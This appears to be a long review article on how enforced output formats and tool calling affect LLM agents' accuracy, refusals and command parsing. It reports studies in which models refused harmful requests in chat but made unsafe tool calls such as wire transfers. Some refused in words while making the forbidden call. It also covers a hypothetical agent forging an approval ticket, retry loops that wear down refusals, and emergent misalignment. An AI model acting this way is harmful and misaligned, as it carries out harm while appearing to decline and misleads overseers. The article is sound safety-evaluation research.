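Developers can usually let a model decide whether to call a tool or force it to call one. Forcing a call guards against omitted calls, the most common failure in the small models that Huang and colleagues examined. But forced calls also had the lowest accuracy in Fan's experiments. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the hard problems in prose, 51% in JSON mode without a schema, 34% with the long schema and 10% when it had to submit its answer through a tool.

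When forced to call the tool, the model in practice wrote only the arguments. Its median output fell from 752 tokens to 328, and it had to fit any reasoning into fields meant for the result. When Fan made the tool optional, GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored it and scored 57%. The larger GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning and then called the tool in 70 of 100 cases, and also scored 57%, about the same as in prose. Fan calls the forced result an interface bottleneck, which seems right, since the tool's format did no harm when the model could reason first.

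A forced call can also leave no visible reasoning. If the cleanup agent deletes the wrong folder this way, the log contains the path but not why the agent chose it. A person who approves each call, or a program that monitors them, can judge only by the call's arguments. Models with a separate channel for reasoning may avoid the loss of accuracy, but an overseer can inspect that reasoning only if the provider shows it.

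### Valid calls with wrong contents

Mathematics problems are a poor substitute for tool calls, and Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling. A function-calling schema can set the answer's format and also rule out wrong answers, for instance by listing the tools that exist.

Verma tested simple calls to Python functions from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. Enforcing the schema raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote only valid calls, and enforcement did not change their shares of correct calls, which were 55.5% and 54.5%, so more than four in ten of each model's calls were valid but wrong. Llama had lost 25 points on arithmetic but lost none here, perhaps because filling in a single call takes little reasoning.

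Format enforcement can replace visible errors with hidden ones, and this is clearer in very small models, which developers use on phones and other cheap hardware. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters 1,000 short problems each. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs fitted the schema and 19.7% contained the right answer. With an enforced schema that had room only for the answer, every output fitted the schema and 11.0% were right. The share of outputs that fitted the schema but were wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

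The drop in accuracy would matter less in use than it appears to, because many of the correct answers given without enforcement were inside broken JSON that a program could not read. If only answers that were both usable and correct are counted, the models scored 12.0% without enforcement and 11.0% with it. Enforcement barely changed how often the software received a correct answer, but it replaced most of the errors a parser would catch with wrong answers in valid JSON, which a parser would accept.

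Ray's calendar experiment comes closest to an agent's work. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to book a meeting with a given person, date, time, duration and topic. All 200 calls in each condition were valid, but 91.5% were correct when JSON was requested in the prompt and only 48.0% when the decoder enforced the schema. Of the 104 wrong calls with enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration. In one, the model booked 180 minutes instead of the requested 30, and a calendar would accept that booking.

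This result is hard to attribute to masking alone. If every unenforced call already satisfied the decoder's rules, the decoder had almost nothing to block, and the two conditions should have produced nearly the same calls. The decoder may have enforced rules beyond the schema, such as a fixed order of fields. Or the prompts may have differed. The template that Ray prints includes an instruction to return JSON and the name of the tool, but not the names of the fields, and a small model could hardly guess names like `duration_minutes` 200 times out of 200. The prompts in the unenforced runs may therefore have included more of the format. Either way, a validity check would have passed every call in both conditions.

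The choices a schema offers can also mislead a model. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, had Qwen3-8B diagnose and correct its own failed answers to questions that required facts from several paragraphs. The model either wrote its diagnosis freely or, under constrained decoding, had to choose one of five error types, such as "hallucination" or "formatting mismatch", and add a rule for the next attempt. Accuracy on 100 questions was 50% with free diagnosis and 38% with constrained decoding. In 96 of 100 first diagnoses under constrained decoding, the model diagnosed a formatting error, and in 58 cases it repeated that diagnosis until its attempts ran out.

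Zhou calls this "structure snowballing" and attributes it to the effort of satisfying the grammar. The evidence is thin, because the difference narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.059) and Zhou selected 55 of the questions because the free-text version eventually solved them, which favors that version. The list of error types is also a simpler explanation than the grammar, since only the constrained version included "formatting mismatch" as a diagnosis to pick. For the cleanup agent, the equivalent would be a required field for the reason a deletion failed, with "invalid path" as the easiest choice, and the agent might keep correcting paths that weren't the problem.

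### The proof that masking does no harm

The no-harm proof by Nguyen and colleagues, from October 2026, covers a whole answer as well as a single token. Let Y* be the correct answer, written as a sequence of T tokens, and let Z_t be the total probability of the tokens that the engine allows at step t. Then

P_masked(Y*) = P_free(Y*) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T)

Since no Z_t is larger than 1, the probability cannot fall. If a model would write the correct answer half the time, and the engine blocks 10% of the probability at one step and 20% at another, the chance rises to 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69. It stays the same only if the engine blocks nothing the model might have written at any step of that answer. The conclusion also holds when the sampler always takes the top-scoring token, because any token of the correct answer that had the top score before masking still has it afterwards.

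The algebra is sound, so the experiments that found a loss must break one of its assumptions.

The proof holds the prompt and the reasoning fixed and applies the mask only to the answer. It therefore doesn't cover the drop in performance from requesting a format, which changes the prompt and caused most of the loss Lee and colleagues found. It also doesn't cover cases where the model reasons inside the required format, since masking may then exclude good lines of reasoning along with bad ones. Nguyen and colleagues say the effect in those cases is indeterminate. When they forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", most did better, but Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.6% on AIME problems.

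Where a model reasons can affect its score far more than masking does. On the four-names task, with masking in both cases, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% when it reasoned inside a JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned in prose and gave only the answer in JSON. Most other models also scored higher when they reasoned in prose, but by a smaller margin, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better when it reasoned inside the field.

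The proof also assumes that the rules permit the correct answer, and it treats that answer as a single sequence of tokens. But the same answer can be written in more than one way. The number 28 can appear as 28.00, and the fields of an object can come in any order. If the engine accepts only some variants, masking can block a correct answer, as the TypeScript decoder did when it turned `isPalindrome` into `isNaN`. Nguyen and colleagues discuss a common case, in which a model wraps correct JSON in the marks that set off code in a chat window. They note that if the developer considers this wrapping acceptable, the schema must allow it for the assumption to hold.

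Nguyen and colleagues counted every unreadable output as wrong, which makes the gains from masking look large. When Gemma 2 9B was asked for JSON without enforcement, it produced readable output for 0.2% of GSM8K problems and scored zero. With masking, it scored 86.7%. But it scored 82.9% without masking when it could reason in prose and add the JSON at the end, so it could evidently already solve most of the problems, and most of the gain from masking came from making its answers readable. Lee and colleagues searched unreadable outputs for the answer, which helps to explain why they found a small loss from masking where Nguyen and colleagues found gains. Neither scoring method measures how well a model does when the harness returns an error and asks for another attempt.

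In the October paper, the largest gains that do not depend on readability came from rules about content. With reasoning in prose, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% on the four-names task both without masking and with a rule that enforced only the JSON. Also requiring the answer to have exactly four letters raised the score to 71.0%. Some answers had dropped or repeated a letter that the model had identified correctly in its reasoning, and the rule steered it back to the correct answer. A tool designer could similarly list the folders that an agent may delete. That would correct a mistyped path, but an agent that had deliberately chosen a forbidden folder would have to name a permitted one instead.

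### Room to reason

Most of the losses in these experiments occurred because the required format left the model less room to reason before it answered. When Fan gave GPT-4o a schema with only an answer field, its score fell from 56.3% to 17.0%. Adding a reasoning field raised it to 58.7%. When Haiku solved a problem in prose but not in the long JSON format, the most common error was skipping part of the derivation.

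Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 110,000 pairs of answers. The structured version was shorter than the free one in 71% of pairs, and the median reduction across all pairs was 162 tokens. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong where the format had shortened or lengthened the output most, and this was equally true with and without masking. This is a correlation, and harder problems may make both changes more likely. But the same models recovered when they had somewhere else to reason, which we would not expect if the link were purely statistical.

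GPT-4o-mini is the main exception. With Fan's long schema it wrote more than it did in prose (852 tokens against 752) but still did far worse, so room alone was not enough. Either the extra fields or the work of filling them in interfered with its reasoning. GPT-5.4-nano under an XML grammar and Llama-3.1-8B under JSON are different cases, because their performance collapsed only when masking began.

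### Reasoning first, formatting later

The remedy is to let the model reason freely and enforce the format only on the result. The simplest version uses two requests, one to get an answer in prose and one to convert it to the required format. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved performance over a single structured answer in 42 of 72 combinations of open model, task and format, and worsened it in 2. It requires a second request and uses roughly twice the tokens, and the conversion can introduce new mistakes.

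Letting the model think before it answers, within a single request, improved 43 combinations but worsened 11, mostly on logic puzzles. It did not help with writing tasks, where asking for LaTeX lowered the quality of the prose itself.

The earlier *Thinking before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gets the same separation in one pass. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, which starts the masking. In the October experiments, this method added fewer than 15 tokens to an answer, usually matched or beat the two-step method, and beat JSON with a reasoning field for most models.

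If a model cannot reason outside the format, the prompt can at least ask for the reasoning first. Fan told models to think and then format within one response, which recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. In a small test of four tiny models, Ray measured 26.8% accuracy with an enforced answer-only schema, 36.5% when the schema also had a rationale field, and 40.7% when formatting came after the solution.

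Many agents already work this way. XGrammar-2, for example, can apply a tool's schema only after the marker that opens a call, leaving everything before the marker unconstrained. Strict mode should then reduce such an agent's accuracy only slightly, provided that nobody forces it to begin with the call, the token limit covers both the reasoning and the arguments, and the schema asks only for what the tool needs. The cleanup agent would compare the versions with the customer list in prose before writing a path and a flag. The call may still disagree with the reasoning. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, models sometimes listed four correct letters and then gave only three of them as the answer.

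### The models and conditions nobody has tested

The strongest model in these experiments is Claude Opus 4.7, which Fan tested only with instructions in the prompt. No experiment includes Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, the models that invented fields in Pi's editing tool, or GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5.1. The trend from older to newer closed models suggests that structured output no longer harms reasoning much on ordinary tasks with short schemas. The evidence on difficult tasks with long schemas is much more limited, and the two results for Sonnet 4.6 there contradict each other.

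The larger gap in the evidence concerns tool calls. The direct tests of enforced calls used models with at most 8 billion parameters and requests that needed a single call. No experiment measured how enforcement affects reasoning in an agent that had been working for hours, although Ronacher and edhiblemeer saw formats break down in long sessions. A useful test would give a current model the same long session and prompt with strict mode on and off, set a generous token limit, and count wrong actions separately from rejected calls. Providers could run it on their own models at little cost.

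## How required formats affect refusals

Suppose a manager tells the cleanup agent to delete a folder of accounting records before the auditors arrive. A model that would refuse in a chat window may still delete the folder as an agent. The decoder may have blocked every token that could have begun a refusal, or the model may refuse less often when it has tools. A test can also make a model look safer than it is by counting a garbled attempt to delete the records as a refusal. All three affect the measured share of harmful requests that a model carries out, so it is easy to mistake one for another.

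### When the grammar leaves no room

The probability of a refusal is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Masking sets a blocked token's probability to zero, so a refusal that contains even one blocked token becomes impossible, however strongly the model favoured it.

Suppose the application forces the agent to call its deletion tool and enforces the schema from the first token, so the output must start with a curly bracket. In response to the manager's request, the model gives 97% of its probability to tokens that begin a refusal, such as "I" or "Sorry", and 3% to the bracket. The engine blocks the refusal tokens and scales the bracket's probability up to 0.03 / 0.03 = 1. The agent is therefore certain to open the call, and it then writes a path.

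The no-harm proof by Nguyen and colleagues assumes that the correct answer satisfies the constraint, so it does not apply when the correct answer is a refusal that the grammar excludes. In that case, masking necessarily reduces the chance of a correct answer to zero, which can be established without an experiment. Developers who force tool calls because their model sometimes omits them also remove the model's ability to decline, and a test that only checks whether calls arrive will not detect this.

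Many agents avoid the problem because their engine starts masking only after the marker that opens a tool call. The model can refuse in prose before the marker, but once the marker appears it has to complete a valid call. Without masking, it could stop partway through the call and refuse, and a strict parser would reject the incomplete call.

A schema can also leave room for a refusal by accident. The deletion tool accepts any string as a path, so the model could write "I can't delete these records" in that field. The tool would find no folder with that name and delete nothing. But the harness would receive an ordinary missing-folder error and might prompt the agent to try again. If the schema accepted only paths from a list of folders that the agent may delete, the model couldn't refuse even in this way.

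OpenAI's guide warns that a model will always try to fit the schema and may make up values when the input is unrelated to it. The guide suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty parameters or a fixed sentence in such cases. An empty path would be a bad choice for a deletion tool, since some programs treat an empty path as the current folder.

### How providers signal a refusal

Commercial strict modes make an exception for refusals. OpenAI returns them in a separate field. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs* page, when Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, the response has the stop reason "refusal" and may not match the schema, because the refusal message "takes precedence over schema constraints".

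A provider could build such an exception in at least two ways. The grammar could include a second branch that opens with a special refusal marker and then allows free text. The model would need training to use that marker, because the engine would still block a refusal that began any other way. Alternatively, a separate program could check the request or the output and stop the generation, regardless of what the model would have written. OpenAI has a separate code, `content_filter`, for output that its service cut off because it contained restricted content, which may leave the JSON incomplete.

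The developer still has to check for these signals. Anthropic's API returns a refusal with status code 200, which normally means the request succeeded. A harness that checks only the status code will pass the refusal to its JSON parser, which will probably report what looks like a formatting error.

Anthropic's page also warns that a field for the model's step-by-step reasoning might lead to a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. This is awkward for developers who add such a field to recover accuracy lost to a required format.

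Constrained decoding does not include these exceptions by default; providers add them to their own services. When a company runs an open model with a grammar engine, the model can produce only what the company's grammar allows. If the company wants the model to be able to refuse, it has to write a refusal into the grammar.

### Adding a refusal option

The simplest way to let a model refuse within a required format is to include a valid option for refusing, such as a tool named `decline` or the value "none" in a list. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 300 harmful requests in Chinese and English, first as open questions and then as multiple-choice questions with no option to decline. On average, the share of answers with concrete, usable harmful content rose from about 5% to just over 50% in the format with the highest rate.

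An explicit refusal option removed most of the problem in several strong models. On a broader measure that also counts answers arguing for a harmful option, GPT-4o's rate on the English questions fell from 34.3% to 1.3%, and Qwen3-Max's from 66.0% to 1.0%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 started below 5% and fell below 1%. Llama-3.1-8B improved little, from 70.0% to 64.7%.

Chen and colleagues changed the prompts and did not mask any tokens. Their formats differed in how much explanation they required and how firmly they required a choice, so the averages do not isolate one cause. But the result for Llama suggests what masking might do. The model chose the refusal option in only 2.0% of cases and refused in its own words in another 33.3%. A decoder that permitted only the listed options would have blocked the larger group of refusals.

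A model can decline in many ways, but a schema usually accepts only one. Suppose no tool fits a request, and the model gives 60% of its probability to sentences that explain this, 10% to the permitted value "None", and 30% to the names of tools. Without masking, it declines 70% of the time. Masking blocks the sentences and scales up the other probabilities, so the model declines only 25% of the time (0.1 / 0.4) and calls a tool the other 75%, even though the schema lets it decline.

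Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured something close to this. Three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, had to choose one of ten tools or answer "None". Each model got 200 requests with a suitable tool on the list and the same 200 requests without one, in English and in Korean. The prompts were identical in three conditions:

- the model wrote freely, with up to 256 tokens
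- the model wrote freely, but generation stopped at the end of the first line
- the decoder allowed only the ten tool names and "None"

Compared with free writing, the constrained decoder clearly reduced correct abstentions in four of the six combinations of model and language, by as much as 29.5 percentage points, and clearly increased them in none. When a request did need a tool, the constraint improved tool selection in every combination. A developer who measured only tool selection would therefore miss the drop in correct abstentions.

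The middle condition separates the effect of the grammar from the effect of a short answer. For the smallest model, adding the grammar to the one-line limit cut correct abstentions from 59.0% to 35.5% in English but raised them from 44.0% to 63.5% in Korean. Much of the gain came from making answers readable, since 545 of the 698 abstentions that the grammar corrected had previously contained no readable answer.

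Lee also estimated how much probability the grammar blocked at the first token. The blocked share strongly predicted the loss on a given request when it was above about 48%, but did not predict it below that level. This supports having the engine report the blocked share as a warning, because a high share might mean that the model would otherwise have refused.

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-3B. Restricting the output to a list of tool names lowered the model's reliability score from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because it pushed the model to name a tool when none was appropriate. Both studies concern tools that do not fit a request. A model may behave differently when it declines a harmful request, particularly if it is much larger and has had extensive safety training.

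### Refusing in chat and acting through tools

Even when a model is free to refuse a harmful request, it can fail to do so. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law and gave them to five open models. Each harmful request had three versions: a chat version without tools, an ordinary one with tools, and a more pressing one with tools. With tools, the models could write an answer or call functions such as `initiate_wire_transfer` and `change_grade`.

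Twenty fixed rules determined whether a call was unsafe, for example because it requested protected health data. The main measure covers only requests that the model had refused in chat:

divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools / requests refused in chat

This prevents a model from getting a high score merely because it seldom refuses anything. The results for the ordinary version with tools were:

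| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

It seems unlikely that the models refused in chat only because they lacked the tools to do the job, since they refused at most 1% of a sample of benign chat requests. But a high refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of behaviour with tools. Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice Llama's.

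Gupta and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. The chat prompts did not mention tools, while the other prompts invoked particular ones, so some of the gap may come from the wording rather than from access to tools. Adding a safety reminder to the system prompt reduced Gemma's divergence from 25% to 3% and Llama's from 37% to 11%, though Qwen's was still 39%.

### The internal refusal signal

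In the same study, Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models. Earlier research had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. Gupta and colleagues estimated this direction by subtracting the average activations for benign chat requests from the average for harmful ones. They then used a new prompt's position along this direction as a refusal signal.

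The signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, and a weaker signal was associated with unsafe calls in all five. In pairs of runs where one made an unsafe call and the other didn't, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

They then restored the signal to its strength in the matching chat prompt. This prevented 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R, whereas nearly all of them should have disappeared if the missing signal were the whole explanation. It prevented 90% in Gemma, which had made few unsafe calls to begin with. In most of the cases where an unsafe call was prevented, the model made no call at all, and 80% to 96% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe. The signal seems to influence whether a model acts but to have little effect on which action it takes.

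The way developers describe tools in the prompt may also weaken the refusal signal. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) compared tool descriptions written as schemas with the same descriptions in plain text. With plain text, harmful and benign requests were clearly separated along the refusal direction when the model began to answer. With schemas, the harmful requests moved towards the benign ones. Because the tools were available in both conditions, this comparison isolates the effect of format better than one between chat and tools. However, it tested only the format of the input, not the effect of enforcing a format on the output.

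### Refusing in words while making the call

Sometimes a model refuses a harmful request in its final message despite having attempted a forbidden tool call in the same run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested for this in six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, using simulated tools in six fields such as finance and infrastructure. Even when system prompts told the models to check whether an action was authorised, this happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs, or about 5%, and all six models did it at least once.

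These cases are less contradictory than they sound, because the benchmark scores the last message, which comes after all the tool calls. A model may look up a patient's records and then decline to pass them on because of what they contain. Cartagena and Teixeira accept that this may have happened in some of the 219 runs, and in 167 of the 219 the model made exactly one forbidden call. A late refusal can still keep information from the user if the tool only reads data, but it would not restore a folder that the cleanup agent had already deleted.

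System prompts also made a large difference. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs (79%) in which it refused in words. Under the same prompt, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7.2%. These models are about a year old, and their successors may behave differently.

Smaller open models also sometimes refuse in writing while making the tool call. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven models a tool for fetching web pages and asked them to use a given page for a harmful purpose. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the calls they made in response. The harmful purpose still made most of the models much less likely to fetch a page. When asked only to summarise the same pages, the models fetched them 95% to 100% of the time.

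Nawal and colleagues also tested whether training a model to refuse in words changes how it uses tools. They fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 benign examples, none of which contained a tool call. Mistral-Nemo's rate of harmful calls fell by 61.5 percentage points, Hermes-3's by 54.8 and Llama-3.1-8B's by 19.6, while all three still made at least 94.9% of the benign calls. In the other four models, the training also damaged ordinary tool use. The researchers ran each model only once, so the differences between models could be partly chance. Still, the three successes are evidence that refusing in words and refusing in actions are not entirely separate skills.

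None of these experiments on tool use tested masking. The models could have written prose but called the tools instead, so turning strict mode off would not have restored the missing refusals. In systems where masking begins only after a call has opened, the model has already selected a tool call before the engine blocks any tokens.

### Missing and malformed calls that count as safe

Command R has the lowest rate of unsafe calls of the five models in Gupta and colleagues' table, more because it rarely calls tools than because it chooses well when to call them. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

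Cartagena and Teixeira's benchmark scores any run without a tool call as safe. With neutral prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. But Claude made no call at all in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, it avoided forbidden ones 24% of the time, compared with 11% to 15% for the others. Making no call is a valid way to refuse, so Claude's advantage is real if it avoided the tools because of the harm, but the score alone cannot show whether it did.

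A model can also give a harmful answer without making a tool call. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B fetched the page for 7.8% of harmful requests, but 64.5% of its responses without a call contained harmful content drawn from its training.

Command R's result comes from infrequent tool use, and there is no sign that its calls were malformed. But malformed calls would distort such scores in the same direction. Gupta and colleagues' rules apply only to calls that the software has already parsed, and Nawal and colleagues count a call only if it is well formed. If a model tries to transfer money but forgets a bracket, both methods would probably record no call.

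A benchmark that doesn't count malformed calls as harmful could make strict mode look dangerous even if the model attempts harm no more often. Suppose a model attempts a harmful call for 40% of requests and a quarter of those calls are malformed. The benchmark would show a rate of 30%. With strict mode on, every call parses and the rate rises to 40%. The 30% figure would also understate the risk in ordinary use, because a harness that returns an error gives the model a chance to fix the call and complete the harmful action.

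A required format can also make a model look safer than it is. One of Gupta and colleagues' rules counts a call as unsafe if a required approval ticket is missing or if its text openly claims to bypass approval. A model that left the field out would fail this rule. Strict mode would force it to fill in the field, and a plausible made-up ticket number might well pass, improving the safety score because the model had forged an approval.

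*Tool Specifications Matter* avoids some of this confusion by sorting responses to harmful requests into refusals, valid harmful calls and invalid output. In the unmodified condition of one of its experiments, 5% of responses were refusals, 95% were valid harmful calls and 0% were invalid. Every benchmark of this kind could report invalid output separately, since doing so takes almost no extra work.

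### Refusals that count as format errors

Software can also mistake a refusal for a formatting failure. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a language model had to label 200 prompts in a fixed format. It produced valid output for 192 and responded to the other eight in ordinary language, with refusals or messages encouraging someone to seek help. Those eight responses ended normally, well within the token limit.

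All eight invalid outputs were for prompts that human reviewers had marked as harmful and related to self-harm. There were only 22 such prompts, so more than a third had no label. The overall validity rate was high, at 96%, but a researcher who discarded the invalid outputs would lose data where it mattered most. The model may have treated a request to classify a prompt as a request to answer it, but the study does not establish why it declined.

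An agent's harness might respond to such a message by retrying the request. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent. A harness that treats refusals as format errors and allows three attempts will get a valid, harmful output in 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of cases, compared with 10% for a single attempt. A developer can cause this unintentionally, because a loop written to retry broken JSON will also repeat a harmful request until the model complies or the attempts run out. The separate refusal signals from OpenAI and Anthropic allow a harness to stop after the first refusal, if its developer has written code to check for them.

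### Format and emergent misalignment

Even before anyone adds a decoder, some models become harmful in ways that depend on format. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this in models fine-tuned on insecure code.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is strongest for questions that resemble the training data. They measured resemblance by comparing the original model's internal activations for a question with its average activations for the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the trained model's answers tended to be less harmful the further a question's activations were from that average, with an average rank correlation of −0.73.

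They also rewrote some of the training sets in a different format without changing their content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into code that returned the same advice. Misalignment rates fell by an average of 52.5% when the format changed. Training examples written as advice affected answers to ordinary questions more than examples written as code.

If resemblance matters this much, a model trained on insecure code might behave worse when asked for output that looks like code, such as JSON. A safety test in ordinary prose would then underestimate the problem. This is only a prediction from Li and colleagues' result, because the rewriting experiment changed the format of the training data, not the format of the answer. The effect would come from training and prompting, so it could occur without masking.

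### The decoder's own effect

None of these studies isolates the decoder's effect on safety refusals, and no other study is known to do so. Lee's comes closest, but it concerns missing tools and very small models. If a grammar excludes refusals completely, the model cannot output one, because masking by definition blocks whatever the grammar doesn't allow. The effect is uncertain when the grammar allows a refusal in only one form, as a provider's strict mode might.

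Researchers could test this by giving an open model the same harmful and benign requests under identical prompts and changing only the mask, using one grammar with a refusal branch and one without. Lee's results suggest adding a free-text control with the same length limit, since a grammar also determines where an answer ends. They would count refusals, valid harmful outputs, valid harmless outputs and malformed outputs separately, and record how much probability the engine blocked at each step.

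Outsiders cannot easily run this test on a commercial model. When a developer turns on structured outputs, Anthropic adds a system prompt that explains the expected format, so the prompt and the decoder change together. A provider could keep the prompt the same and turn off only the mask.

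## How an emitted call is parsed, repaired and executed

A grammar engine constrains a tool call only while the model is writing it. The harness then decodes the call and passes it to other programs, each of which parses the text by its own rules. The cleanup agent's path was split at a space during this stage, after the model had written the call correctly.

### Five hops from the model to the program

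Yang and colleagues divide a command's route into five hops. At each hop, one program writes out the command and the next reads it. Suppose an agent on Windows has to run a line of JavaScript, `console.log("test")`, which prints "test". Its tool runs commands in PowerShell, a Windows shell, and the command starts Node, which runs JavaScript.

| Hop | What happens | Text that arrives |
|---|---|---|
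| Tool serialisation | The harness decodes the JSON in the tool call | `node -e 'console.log("test")'` |
| Host wrapper | The harness starts PowerShell with the command | `node -e 'console.log("test")'` |
| Shell parse | PowerShell separates the program from its arguments | `console.log("test")` |
| Process interface | PowerShell hands the argument to Node | `console.log(test)` |
| Target parser | Node reads the argument as JavaScript | a variable named `test` |

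PowerShell takes everything between the single quotes literally. But Windows passes arguments to a new program as one string, which the program has to split itself. PowerShell 5.1 inserts the argument into that string without escaping the inner double quotes, so Node's start-up code treats them as marks around an argument and removes them. JavaScript then reads `test` as a variable name and reports an error because no such variable exists.

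A slightly different line would cause no error. `console.log("1"+"2")` joins two pieces of text and prints 12, but without the quotation marks it adds two numbers and prints 3.

The model could have escaped the inner quotes with backslashes, but that would have been wrong on a route that delivers the text unchanged. The correct escaping depends on how many parsers process the command. A tool description that only names the shell omits this information.

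Yang and colleagues call this mechanism quote consumption. They name three others:

- **Re-expansion:** a program treats literal text as an instruction. A Windows batch file replaces `%PATH%` with a list of folders, and a Bash shell set up for typing replaces `!x` with an earlier command that begins with x.
- **Truncation:** part of the text disappears. Git Bash, a version of the Bash shell for Windows, cuts a quoted argument after about 8,000 characters and merges each pair of backslashes into one. The older Windows shell, cmd.exe, ends a command at its first line break.
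- **Arity change:** the program receives too many or too few arguments, as when the cleanup agent's path became two.

Several steps can alter the same call, and an early change can make a later one hard to detect. Some harnesses add the agent's command to the text that starts PowerShell, which causes quotes to be removed twice, first at the wrapper and then at the process interface. In the researchers' benchmark, repairing both steps made 69 failed tasks succeed when commands were run this way. Repairing only the wrapper fixed 31 of those tasks, and repairing only the process interface fixed none.

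### What happened to real calls

Yang and colleagues collected 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex had made on Windows for six developers at one company over 11 weeks. Rerunning the commands would be unsafe, so they replayed each call only as far as the hop under study, where a substitute program reported the text it received and executed nothing. They then used the receiving program's own parser to check whether the sent and received texts meant the same thing. Comparing the texts character by character is misleading because different texts can be equivalent. In one check, that method marked 15 of 35 calls as changed when their meaning was the same.

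Most of the calls were too simple to go wrong, but the researchers classed 11,982 as exposed because they contained code, escape sequences, long text or similar hazards. The route changed 1,199 of these (10.0%), or about 2.5% of all the calls. Claude Code's Bash tool handled 7,491 of the exposed calls and changed 902 (12.0%). It changed 67.0% of the calls that contained a pair of backslashes and every call of at least 8,000 characters.

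Calls that the tool cut short failed with an error, but merged backslashes usually caused no error. Of 663 calls with merged backslashes that ran before the researchers installed a repair, 535 (80.7%) carried out the wrong action without reporting an error. Suppose the cleanup agent is checking whether any settings file still mentions `C:\work\builds`. It correctly doubles the backslashes in its search pattern, because a single backslash has a special meaning there. If Git Bash merges them, the agent searches for the wrong text and finds nothing, just as it would if no file mentioned the folder.

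These rates may not be typical. In Windows sessions from two outside developers, the researchers found that only 7 of 657 exposed calls had changed, all 7 silently. But the rate measured for the six developers is a lower bound, because the researchers replayed the Bash calls through the shortest wrapper that Claude Code generates, and longer wrappers damaged calls that the short one delivered intact.

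All ten harnesses in the study changed something, though the evidence ranges from thousands of real calls to 20 test strings. These are the results for six of them:

| Harness | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Bash tool | 902 of 7,491 exposed calls | none |
| Codex | 172 of 2,084 exposed calls | none |
| Aider | 4 of 20 test strings | 72 commands |
| OpenHands | not measured | 34 commands |
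| SWE-ReX | not measured | 13 commands |
| Terminus-2 | not measured | 186 of 245 risky inputs |

Linux gives a new program a list of separate arguments, so harnesses that passed a command to Bash as one argument delivered it unchanged. All 161,214 Codex calls that the outside developers contributed on Linux arrived as written. Commands changed only when a harness processed them before Bash read them, or used a different shell. OpenHands escaped special characters that needed no escaping, SWE-ReX split commands and rejoined them with semicolons, and Aider passed Bash commands to a simpler shell.

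Terminus-2 types commands into a Bash session as a person would, so a tab triggers automatic completion and an exclamation mark can recall an old command. If Bash cannot find the old command, it prints the error "event not found". In public records, this error appears in 1,532 of 113,674 runs from harnesses that type commands, and in none of the 90,036 runs from harnesses that pass commands to a non-interactive shell.

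Tools that take structured arguments can have the same problem. Yang and colleagues tested 22 servers that offer tools to agents through MCP, a common protocol, and 10 of them altered a test string. One server for fetching web pages turned a backslash in an address into a forward slash and reported success. Another, asked to write a file named `a:b` on Windows, stored the text in a hidden part of a file named `a` and also reported success.

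### Blaming the model

When a changed call causes an error, the error message usually seems to be about the text the model wrote. Of the 47,828 calls, 426 ended in a Bash or Python parse error. Yang and colleagues trace 306 of these errors to the route, 84 to the model, and 36 to another program that the command had started. The agent recovered from 162 of the 306 route failures by retrying. It retried and gave up in 30 cases, and never retried in the other 114.

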